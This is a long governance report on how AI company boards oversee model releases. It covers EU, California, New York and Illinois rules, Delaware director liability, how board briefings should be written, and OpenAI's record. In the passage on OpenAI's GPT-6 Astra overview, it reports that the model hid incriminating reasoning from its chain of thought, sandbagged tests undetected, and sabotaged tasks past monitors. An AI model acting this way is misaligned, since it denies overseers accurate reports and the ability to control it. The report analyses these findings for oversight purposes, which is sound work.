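No law in Europe or the United States appears to require an AI company's directors to approve a model before release. Legislators have mostly required the company to write down how it judges severe risks, follow what it wrote, and report to officials, and have largely let the company decide the board's role. A European code of practice is the most specific about what directors should do. Directors face the greatest personal legal risk under Delaware company law, because shareholders can sue those who made no real effort to learn about dangers central to the business.

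### What must a developer show in Europe?

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers one of the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe, wherever the company is based. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties under Article 55. The company must test the model for "systemic" risks (roughly, large-scale harm to the public), assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. Article 55 doesn't mention directors.

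The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, sets out the duties under the Act in more detail. Following the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't follow it must show in some other way that they meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

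According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, get access to a model, or order a recall. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

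Under the Code, a company may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. It must define measurable risk tiers in advance, based on what a model can do, and explain why staying within its criteria keeps the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case tests understate the model's abilities or people get around the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. But the company sets its own limit for acceptable risk, and may describe the risk in words instead of numbers.

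The company records its reasoning in a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must contain:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risk, including the safety margin
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail
- an account of how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision
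- all test results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test

The samples let a reader check whether the model performed as well as it could and whether the scoring was too generous. The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except for national security. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The Office can challenge a release but doesn't license it beforehand, and it may not see the full evidence until three weeks after customers get the model.

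The Office's staff also have to be able to judge that evidence. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting backed a proposal to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people and warned that its staff constantly faced urgent deadlines.

### Who has to tell the supervising body, and what?

The Code separates four jobs that a company might otherwise give to the same few people. It presumes that a company has allocated them properly if it follows this pattern:

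| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages the risk | A specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body |
| Owning the risk | Executives who run the activities that create it, such as the head of research |
| Supporting and monitoring the work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development |
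| Assuring the supervising body that the work is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk would not fit the third row, because the director works under the executive in charge of building Meta's models. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements, and any company can depart from the pattern if it can show that its own arrangement is suitable.

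The supervising body must receive "assurance about the adequacy" of the company's risk assessments and safeguards, but the European Commission's Code doesn't entitle directors to the Model Report or to notice before a particular launch. A yearly statement from the internal auditors that the process works might be enough, even if the directors never saw the results for the company's most dangerous model.

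Directors can still use the Code to ask for more information. The company has to write the Model Report anyway, so sending it to them takes almost no extra work. The company also has to record the key decisions in its risk assessments and show that record to the AI Office on request. The record could make it obvious if the directors were left out of a decision.

### What do the American states require?

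California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of the most advanced models, and its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its central provision, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (available online at Public.Law), requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risk.

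A company must describe in its framework how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. It must also describe the internal governance practices that make sure staff carry out the framework. The statute doesn't define "extensively" or require a board committee, briefing or vote.

SB 53 makes a company's voluntary framework legally binding. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law), a company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. But this makes vague promises safer than precise ones, because a company can hardly break a promise to use its judgement, unlike a promise to hold back any model above a stated test score.

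The penalty is also small. In the invented example earlier, a delay cost the company $200 million, so a $1 million fine would hardly affect its decision. A court order could matter far more. In its November lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, California is asking for an injunction as well as penalties.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) called SB 53 a "foundational but limited" regime and questioned whether disclosure is an adequate answer to catastrophic risk. The legislators largely acknowledged this limit in their findings, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), where they wrote that they meant to increase transparency and that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. Disclosure does at least give outsiders a promise to check, which they lacked before companies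 published frameworks.

SB 53 also covers unreleased models. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* explains that they do so every three months or on another schedule they specify. A summary may arrive late, because a company can start using a new model just after sending the previous one. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, notes that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement. Another model could be available internally for that long between two quarterly summaries.

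Only one part of SB 53 clearly requires a company to give its directors information. Large developers must let employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents report dangers anonymously, and must share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. The rule gives directors information that executives can't lawfully filter, but it doesn't help much with an imminent launch because a warning could take three months to arrive. Companies also don't have to open the anonymous channel to staff in other jobs.

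New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. New York's legislature first passed a version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have banned the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed this legal rule for deployment decisions and brought the act close to SB 53.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
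|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law requires developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year to undergo an audit, a requirement that the law firm Latham & Watkins describes as a first. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but the final law does not.

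The audit rules address some obvious ways a developer could get a favorable audit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) explains that the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and that the developer must publish a summary within 30 days. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings and that the auditor must get access to the necessary materials.

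But this is a compliance audit, which checks whether the company did what its framework promised, so a company with a weak framework can pass easily. An audit would be most useful to directors when the framework is precise, because they could learn from it whether staff ran the tests and applied the safeguards that executives had described to the board. The audit would usually come too late to affect the release.

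### When can shareholders sue directors who didn't know?

Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, as is OpenAI's business, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. Since the 1996 Caremark case, those duties have included oversight. Directors breach this duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important risks to their attention, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore what it shows.

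*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an American ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A shareholder used his right to inspect company records, then sued, alleging that managers had received reports of contamination before the deaths but had not passed them on to the board. The directors did hear some favourable news about food safety.

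Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule about what managers had to report. The directors argued that the company followed food regulations and that managers regularly told them about operations. The Delaware Supreme Court still let the case go ahead. It held that a company can comply with regulations without its board monitoring safety, and that food safety was "mission critical" for a company selling only ice cream.

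In its 2021 *Boeing* decision, Delaware's Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to a far more complex product. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software had pushed the plane's nose down after a faulty sensor reading. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the directors did not discuss it regularly, and that employees' safety complaints had no way to reach the board. Managers reported on safety when they chose to, and mostly in connection with production and business problems.

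The court also let the shareholders argue that the board, besides failing to build a reporting system, had ignored an obvious sign of danger. The shareholders alleged that after the first crash, the directors accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe and did not investigate for themselves.

Both courts were deciding only whether the alleged facts, if true, would justify a claim, so neither found that the directors had done wrong. Boeing's case then settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

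It remains very hard to hold directors liable for failed oversight. The judge in Caremark called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Shareholders still have to show bad faith, which means that directors knew they were not doing their job, so poor oversight alone is not enough. In 2022, the Court of Chancery dismissed a case against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to reach thousands of its customers. The shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the two years before the attack. But the board had assigned the subject to committees, and the judge did not infer bad faith from the committees' failure to report back. He also noted that the directors had not allowed the company to break the law.

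### How far does this carry over to AI?

Severe risk from models is at least arguably "mission critical" for a company that sells little else. Directors would face a serious risk of liability if they had no committee for the subject, received no regular reports and learned of a disaster from the newspapers. OpenAI and Anthropic have set up committees and reporting procedures, so a shareholder suing over a disaster would probably have to prove that the directors ignored a clear warning. The Hugging Face attack was such a warning for OpenAI's directors, and after a second such attack a court would look closely at what they had done since the first.

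SB 53 may make such claims easier to bring. The SolarWinds directors could say that the company had broken no law, but a large AI developer that violates its own framework now breaks California law. Delaware also doesn't allow directors to knowingly break the law, even if doing so is profitable. A director who approved a release knowing it violated the framework couldn't defend the choice on the grounds that the fine was only $1 million.

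However, shareholders bring these cases on the company's behalf, to recover the company's losses. If a model helps criminals attack a hospital and the developer loses neither money nor customers, the shareholders may have nothing to recover, no matter how much harm the attack did. The oversight duty therefore protects the public only to the extent that a disaster would also hurt the company.

Directors of public benefit corporations, such as Anthropic and OpenAI Group, still have the ordinary duty of oversight. Delaware also requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated public benefit. This gives directors a good legal defense if they delay a profitable model, but it gives the public no right to sue if they don't delay it.

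Delaware law also protects directors' decisions about how to strike the balance. Directors satisfy their duties if the decision is informed, they have no conflict of interest, and at least some people of sound judgement would approve it. Most release decisions would probably meet these conditions. A critic's best chance is to argue that the decision was uninformed, because directors who approved a release without asking for the evidence may lose this protection. A charter that commits the company to developing AI safely would also make it hard for directors to claim that safety wasn't central to the business.

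Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares, or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less, can sue over the balance itself. Anthropic's listing in November greatly reduced the stake needed to sue, since 2% of the company would cost billions of dollars. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit and has no shareholders, and the attorneys general who negotiated its restructuring are better placed to hold its directors to their duties.

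Delaware's courts don't appear to have ruled on a board's oversight duties at an AI developer yet. But the existing cases give directors a strong reason to insist on regular reports and to have their questions recorded in the minutes. Shareholders who inspect a company's records mainly see minutes and board papers. If these never mention a risk, a judge may infer that the directors never discussed it.

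### What did the White House accord add?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during development and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also checks the monitoring. An independent board committee oversees these three layers, receives reports from the internal team and the external auditor or evaluator, and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

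On paper, the accord gives directors more information than SB 53 or the EU Code does, because the committee hears from the evaluator as well as from management. If the evaluator disagreed with the executives about a model, the directors would have a good chance of finding out. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI probably have to change the most to meet the accord, since OpenAI and Anthropic already had board safety committees.

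The accord also omits much that would determine how useful the committee is. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards themselves. The committee is not asked to approve releases, and the accord sets no deadline for sending it the evaluator's report before a launch.

The accord has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it created no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored it could still face a claim for misleading investors or customers if it had told them it was complying.

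The signatories accepted that lawmakers might later make these measures law. If Congress did, directors would gain a legal right to the evaluator's findings but could lose some state protections. SB 53, including its provision for quarterly reports to directors, does not apply where federal law preempts it.

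## What should a board briefing contain?

The law leaves most of a board briefing's contents to the company, so it makes sense to start from what directors need to do with the briefing. They must understand a release decision well enough to answer for it, and be able to test the case for release and change the decision if that case is weak.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) divides understanding into five abilities. A decision-maker should be able to trace the conclusion back to the evidence, explain it in their own words, predict how it would change if some evidence turned out weaker, challenge it, and say what staff would have to revise before the case could justify the decision. The researchers worry that companies now produce safety documents quickly and with AI's help, so a document can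 look coherent even if nobody has understood it. They have devised tests of the five abilities but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

To do all this, a director needs ten things from a briefing:

1. the decision sought and the alternatives to it
2. the rule that applies
3. the evidence and its weaknesses
4. the safeguards and how often they fail
5. the residual risk and how uncertain it is
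6. any departures from company policy
7. disagreement among staff
8. the views of outside reviewers
9. the pressures to launch
10. the conditions for reversing the decision

### Understanding the decision

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) advises companies to show decision-makers the possible actions, the consequences of each and how likely those consequences are. The paper's example has only two actions, approving the release and refusing it. Most companies have more options, such as releasing the model to vetted customers, switching off a risky feature or running another test. If the only alternative to a release seems to be cancelling it, directors may well approve a weak safety case.

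Directors can also answer the wrong question, for example by considering only the public launch of a model that staff already use. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want decision-makers to explain why they are making this decision rather than another, because understanding everything else well won't help if the question is wrong.

The briefing should quote the version of the rule in force and explain any vague words in it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest defining "unacceptable risk" as, for instance, more than a stated chance of losing more than a stated sum. Few companies have set such thresholds, but executives can at least write down how they interpreted the words for this release. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI 75% for its go/no-go decision procedure, but a director can't tell from a clear procedure what "sufficiently minimize"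 meant for a particular model.

### Testing the case

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) gives four reasons why a developer's tests may mislead. The company may never have tested for some ability. Laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people who test a model are often the people who built it, and they want to launch it. Finally, most tests show what a model does but not why. Directors therefore need to know who ran the tests, how long they had, and what they left out.

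Small doubts about the parts of a safety case also add up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they would have needed about 99.3% confidence in each part. With 95% confidence in each part, their confidence in the whole would have been only about 70% (0.95⁷). So seven findings that each deserve "high confidence" may support a fairly weak conclusion. The calculation treats the parts as independent, and more thorough cases score lower because every extra claim reduces the total. It is more useful for finding the weakest part than for measuring safety.

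A board briefing should say how often safeguards fail, because even good ones do. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that refusals and classifiers (automated filters that look for harmful requests or answers) miss a measurable share of what they should stop, which can add up to a serious risk when many people use a model. A filter that misses 1% of harmful requests lets through about 100 in every 10,000, and an attacker can keep trying until a request gets through.

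Executives should tell the board that there is a 1% chance of harm, rather than a 99% chance of no harm. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend describing risks in negative terms because people take more risks when they hear the positive version. For example, patients are more likely to accept a drug when a doctor says they have a 90% chance of no side effects than when the doctor says they have a 10% chance of side effects.

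Some risk will remain whatever the safeguards. In safety-critical industries, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), developers document everything they have done about each residual risk, and a "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. A board briefing should estimate each residual risk, with a range, and name its risk owner. OpenAI already asks staff to assess the residual risk in each Safeguards Report, so passing that assessment to the board would take very little work.

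A board briefing should report any departure from policy, such as a shortened test or a changed pass mark, even if the change was reasonable. The case for this comes from banking and insurance. In 2019 the Australian companies regulator, ASIC, found that managers too often operated outside the risk limits their boards had approved, particularly for the risk of breaking the law. Its review covered only seven financial institutions, according to AICD's *ASIC Corporate Governance Taskforce* (2019), but AI developers also have boards that approve limits and managers who work to deadlines.

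Disagreement is easy to lose when several people edit a document. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues would have reviewers ask whether a safety case represents dissenting experts or has "smoothed away" their views. The surest way to preserve dissent is to let dissenters write their own paragraph. Barrett, Fox and colleagues also recommend hiring outsiders explicitly to find flaws, since developers have blind spots about their own systems. These reviewers should write their own paragraph too. If the company summarized their findings, "we found no flaw in the two days we had" could become "outside experts found no flaw".

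The briefing should describe launch pressures because they affect how far directors can trust the rest of it. Schuett argues that the high cost of a pause gives the people involved strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Directors can allow for these incentives if they know who set the launch date, what a delay would cost and whether a rival is about to launch.

### Changing the decision

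A decision to release a model rests on evidence that may soon go out of date, so executives should say beforehand what would make them reverse it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues reproduce wording in which an evaluator gives reasons for accepting a case and identifies the evidence that could disprove it. Although such a statement is harder to write, it is easier to check than a promise to "monitor the situation".

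The safety case they studied has a timetable for reversal. The company promises that its monitors will detect a new kind of cyberattack within one day, and that staff will revise the case within five days and take the system offline within one more. The researchers caution that staff may not follow the procedure because of pressure to keep the system running, and suggest that an independent authority oversee shutdowns.

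A board could take on that role, but directors in several countries would struggle to act within a day. They can decide in advance who may switch the model off without asking them. If the company plans to publish the weights, the briefing should state plainly that publication is irreversible.

### Who checks what the executives write?

Directors could receive all ten items and still have only the executives' word that they are accurate. Other industries deal with this problem through the Three Lines Model, a way of dividing responsibility for risk that the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. The first line is the people who make and sell the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line, such as a risk or compliance team, supports and challenges them. The third line, internal audit, is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board.

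Schuett explains that a chief risk officer reports how large a risk is, while the head of internal audit, the third line, tells the board how much to trust that report and might warn, for example, that the method behind it is flawed. At an AI developer, auditors could sit in on discussions of test results, check whether staff had followed the safety framework or merely ticked its boxes, and receive complaints from employees who don't trust their managers.

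Gomez and colleagues divide this work into audits of the model, of the systems around it (such as monitoring and the security of the weights), and of governance, which includes release decisions and the power to override them. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce experts and go out of date quickly as people invent new jailbreaks. Audits of governance are cheaper and stay valid for longer. In December 2025, the researchers found little evidence that outside checks on AI developers covered governance at all.

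A governance audit is probably the easiest improvement for most boards, because an experienced auditor doesn't need to know how to build a model to tell whether anyone skipped a required test. It has to be quick, though. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit could arrive three releases late. For each briefing, an auditor might only have time to check the figures against the underlying reports and write a sentence on what they could not confirm.

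Schuett warns that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it needs people skilled enough to recognise a bad method. The Three Lines Model also has critics, although most listed companies use it. A board that gets separate reports from auditors, evaluators and compliance staff can suffer from "assurance fatigue", so someone should combine the reports.

### How the Columbia slide lost the danger

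In January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The impact opened a breach in the wing's leading edge, which destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew on their return, according to the accident board's summary on Spaceflight Now. While Columbia was still in orbit, a team of engineers assessed the damage and briefed NASA staff with slides from Boeing.

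The Columbia Accident Investigation Board printed one of these slides in its report, with comments by Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information. The title was "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Tufte noted that "conservatism" described the choice of models for predicting the damage, not the damage itself. A busy manager could easily have concluded from the title that the engineers had made a cautious estimate and found no great danger to the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat.

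The most important fact, that the foam was far larger than anything tested, was at the bottom of the slide. The engineers estimated its volume at 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times that of the 3-cubic-inch pieces in the tests (later analysis reduced this to 400 times). The test data were therefore little help in predicting what the foam would do. Tufte proposed a more accurate title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

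The engineers included the figure, but they spread 11 simple sentences over six levels of headings and bullet points and put the figure on one of the lowest. They also used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings that Tufte read as ranging from barely detectable to damaging enough to kill everyone.

Staff then shortened the first version of the briefing to fit the schedule, but it still took 40 minutes. By the time it reached the meeting of the managers in charge of the mission, it was a three-minute item. Those managers never received the e-mails in which engineers had described their worries and proposed what to do next.

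Managers had also refused the engineers' request for images of the wing, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence that could have proved it. The accident board said NASA had reversed the burden of proof, since people running a high-risk operation should have to show that it is safe. AI developers try to avoid the same mistake when they treat a model as dangerous because they "cannot rule out" that it is.

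A realistic test would have been far more informative than the old data. That July, investigators fired a 0.76 kg piece of foam at a panel from a shuttle's wing, as Warwick reported, and it punched a hole 400 mm square. In an earlier test, a corner of the foam struck first and the panel only cracked. Even a test with foam of the right size could have understated the danger if engineers had tried only one angle. The panels were also made of a different material from the tiles in the slide's title.

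A title that stated the mismatch would have been much harder to ignore, even in three minutes. But it would be unfair to blame the slide for the disaster. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave much of its attention to how NASA was organised, including safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme for funding and were largely silent during the flight.

### One model, two briefings

The invented model from the numerical example shows how this could happen at an AI company. The stakes are still $100 billion of damage against a $200 million delay, which puts the limit on the chance of danger at 0.2%, and the model has passed two tests. Here is a poor briefing for the board, with some further invented details:

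> We have finished testing the new model. Two separate tests found no dangerous ability, and our filter blocks 97% of harmful requests. We put the chance that the model is dangerous at 0.065%, below our limit of 0.2%. Outside experts have reviewed the work, and the head of testing supports the launch on 1 June. We ask the board to note the decision.

A good briefing on the same model would still fit on a page:

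| Item | Briefing |
|---|---|
| Decision sought | We ask the board to approve a six-week delay for a third test, at a cost of $30 million. |
| Alternatives | Release on 1 June, with expected harm of $259 million, or wait until we have removed the danger, at a cost of $200 million. |
| Rule | We release only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below 0.2%. |
| Evidence | The model passed two tests, but they may share a flaw. We built 20 dangerous models that get past the first test, and the second caught only 12 of them. We did not test attacks that last longer than a day. |
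| Safeguards | Our filter missed 30 of 1,000 harmful requests (3%). It was on during both tests, so the estimate below allows for it. |
| Residual risk | We estimate 0.26%, with a range of 0.13% to 0.39% for the overlap between the tests. This assumes that 5% of models like this one are dangerous. If 1% are, the estimate falls to 0.05%. |
| Departures from policy | Our policy calls for ten days of testing by experts. They had six. |
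| Dissent | The head of testing would release now. She thinks that 1% is the better assumption. |
| Independent views | An outside laboratory had the model for two days. It confirmed our scores but doubts that the tests are independent. Internal audit checked the figures but not the 5% assumption. |
| Launch pressures | The sales team chose 1 June because a rival plans to launch on 8 June. |
| Reversal | If the third test flags the model, we will wait until we have removed the danger. After release, the head of security can switch the model off without asking anyone if one customer gets past the filter repeatedly. |

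The most important difference is in the evidence. The 0.065% in the poor version depends on an unstated assumption that the two tests make independent mistakes. In every 10,000 models, 50 are dangerous and get past the first test. A second test that catches 12 in 20 of these would leave 20. Since 7,695 safe models also pass, 20 of the 7,715 models that pass would be dangerous, or 0.26%, which is above the limit. Because 12 in 20 is a small sample, the second test's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, which gives the range in the good version.

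The alternatives matter almost as much. If directors could choose only between release and the full delay, they should choose the delay, which would cost $200 million, compared with $259 million for release. But if the third test caught 90% of the remaining dangerous models and wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones, the average cost per model would be about $76 million: $30 million for the test, about $20 million for delays to flagged models and about $26 million for damage from the dangerous models it missed. Even if the test caught only half of the dangerous models, the total would be about $180 million.

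Directors can also see what the disagreement is about. Under the head of testing's assumption, releasing now would cost about $50 million on average and running the third test about $55 million, so she is right to prefer release. But the extra test wastes only $5 million if her assumption is correct, while skipping it costs more than $180 million if the assumption is wrong. The poor version included her support for the launch but left out the assumption behind it, so directors couldn't see the question they most needed to discuss.

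The remaining changes are simpler. Saying that a filter misses 3% rightly sounds worse than saying it blocks 97%. "Outside experts have reviewed the work" is true, but it leaves out that they doubted its main assumption. The shortened testing and the rival's launch are both warnings that staff may have hurried. In the poor version, executives ask directors to "note" a decision without telling them what would reverse it. In the good one, directors can approve or refuse, and they know what will happen next.

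### How does OpenAI's overview of Astra compare?

On 3 September 2026, the day it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published *Safety overview* (2026), a list of the most important things to know about the safety of the launch. The paper that directors received is not public, and they may have had everything that the overview leaves out. OpenAI also refers readers to a much fuller system card. But the overview is about as long as a one-page briefing, and it shows what the company chose to put first.

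OpenAI deserves credit for presenting the bad news plainly. The first of its seven points is that Astra meets the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI states in the heading of the fifth that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a manager who read only the headings would learn this. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

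OpenAI also said it was not more alarmed because the findings came largely from tests in which staff instructed the model to evade monitoring, and because its other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules.

A director would still have to connect this point with two others. OpenAI describes monitoring as an extra layer of protection against misbehaviour, so it matters how much protection remains if the model can sometimes evade it. OpenAI also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flags came from monitors that read the chain of thought, some of the drop could reflect misbehaviour that the monitors missed. OpenAI may have ruled this out, but doesn't address it in the overview.

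Halving the flags also means little without a starting figure, since Astra might have had 5 flags or 5,000. Nearly all the results in the overview are comparisons with Sol, and OpenAI gives no failure rate for any safeguard. The overview uses "significant" or "significantly" ten times, twice as often as the engineers did on the Columbia slide. A model can be significantly safer than the last one and still be too dangerous to release, especially if it is also far more capable.

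In the overview, OpenAI gives no overall estimate of the residual risk. The closest it comes is a remark that the danger of Astra evading the monitors may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It mentions no alternatives, such as a smaller release, and no disagreement among staff. Outsiders helped search for jailbreaks, but OpenAI doesn't report their opinions. It also doesn't discuss launch pressures, departures from policy or what would lead it to withdraw the model.

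Some of these gaps are normal in a public document, since few companies would publish their internal arguments. The failure to discuss residual risk is harder to excuse, because OpenAI promised in its 2025 framework to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions. In the overview, it lists many improvements but doesn't explain why they were enough.

### Would directors understand it, and read it?

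Most directors can't judge a test of hacking ability. A better briefing won't make them experts, but they don't need to be. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues allow for "warranted deference", in which a decision-maker relies on someone else's understanding of part of a case but knows what that part is for and has good reasons to trust the person. They propose that decision-makers keep a register of what they don't understand and record whether the decision depends on each entry.

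In the invented example, a director doesn't need to know how the filter works, because only its failure rate affects the decision, but she does need to know whether the two tests might miss the same models. If she doesn't understand that point, she should ask until she does, find a good reason to trust somebody who does, or decline to approve the release.

Busy people don't read long papers. The Australian regulator, ASIC, found that companies had buried important risks in dense, voluminous board packs. Some were so long that their purpose might have been to "absolve reporters from exercising judgment" about what to omit, according to a remark quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. ASIC's *Director and officer oversight of non‑financial risk report* (2019) called on boards to demand papers with a clear order of priority.

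The Columbia briefing shows that shortening a paper can make it worse, so a length limit isn't enough. A fixed list of items on the first page helps because readers notice a blank space next to "Dissent" but not a missing paragraph. The full reports can go in an annex, and someone who didn't write the first page, such as an internal auditor, should check it against them. Barrett, Fox and colleagues also recommend testing such summaries on readers beforehand. If those readers wrongly conclude that the tests were independent, the page needs rewriting.

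Lawyers may raise the most serious objection. After a disaster, a claimant could use as evidence a board paper in which executives had put the chance of danger at 0.26% and recorded that testers had six days instead of ten. Executives who know this may brief directors orally or use vaguer words.

But the figures stay in the company's files even if directors never see them. Staff need them to make the decision, and European officials can demand much of the same reasoning. If directors don't see the figures, the company loses evidence that they made an informed choice, which is their best protection under Delaware law. Australian law, similarly, already makes boards responsible for getting enough information to make informed decisions (Conventus Law, 2019). A company can reduce the danger by keeping speculation about blame out of the briefing and getting legal advice in a separate document.

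That answer works better for directors than for the company, which might still pay more in damages because of a candid document. Executives will therefore always have some reason to soften what they write. This is a good argument for directors to decide what the briefing must contain themselves, before any particular launch is at stake, and to refuse to consider a release until every item has an answer.

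## When were reviews bypassed or rushed?

Most of what the public knows about skipped or rushed release reviews concerns OpenAI, largely because Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival developer, sued OpenAI over its shift from charity to business. At the trial in spring 2026, former OpenAI directors and executives testified under oath before a jury. Directors at other developers have not had to give similar testimony, so these cases don't show that OpenAI was more careless than its rivals.

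Three questions apply to each case: did a rule cover the release, did the people who had to apply it know the facts, and were they willing to act on them? The right fix depends on the answers. A stricter rule, for example, won't help directors who never hear about the launch.

### Did OpenAI's board know about ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, was then on the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company. She said in a podcast interview, The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), that nobody had told the directors about the launch in advance and that they learned of it on Twitter. She described this as part of a pattern in which Sam Altman had for years made the board's job difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting events and sometimes lying (Fortune, 2024).

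Toner repeated the claim about ChatGPT under oath in May 2026. According to the Daily Journal, she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things". Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* adds that she first heard of the release when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. This differs slightly from finding out on Twitter, but management did not tell the board in either version.

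Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the release had greatly worried board members because nobody had communicated with them, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis has children with Musk, so she is not a neutral witness, but Toner had given her own account two years before the trial.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have disputed that the directors had no notice of ChatGPT's launch. In its favour, no published rule required notice, and the launch didn't look like a major one. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview, and it ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 family, which developers had already been using for months.

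A capability threshold would not have flagged the launch of ChatGPT, because the model was hardly more capable than those OpenAI already sold. The main change was that anyone could now use it through a free chat window. OpenAI's executives now brief the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on major releases, but this depends on someone recognising that a release is major, and apparently few people at the company did so in November 2022. A rule that directors be sent one line about every public launch would have worked better and taken almost no effort.

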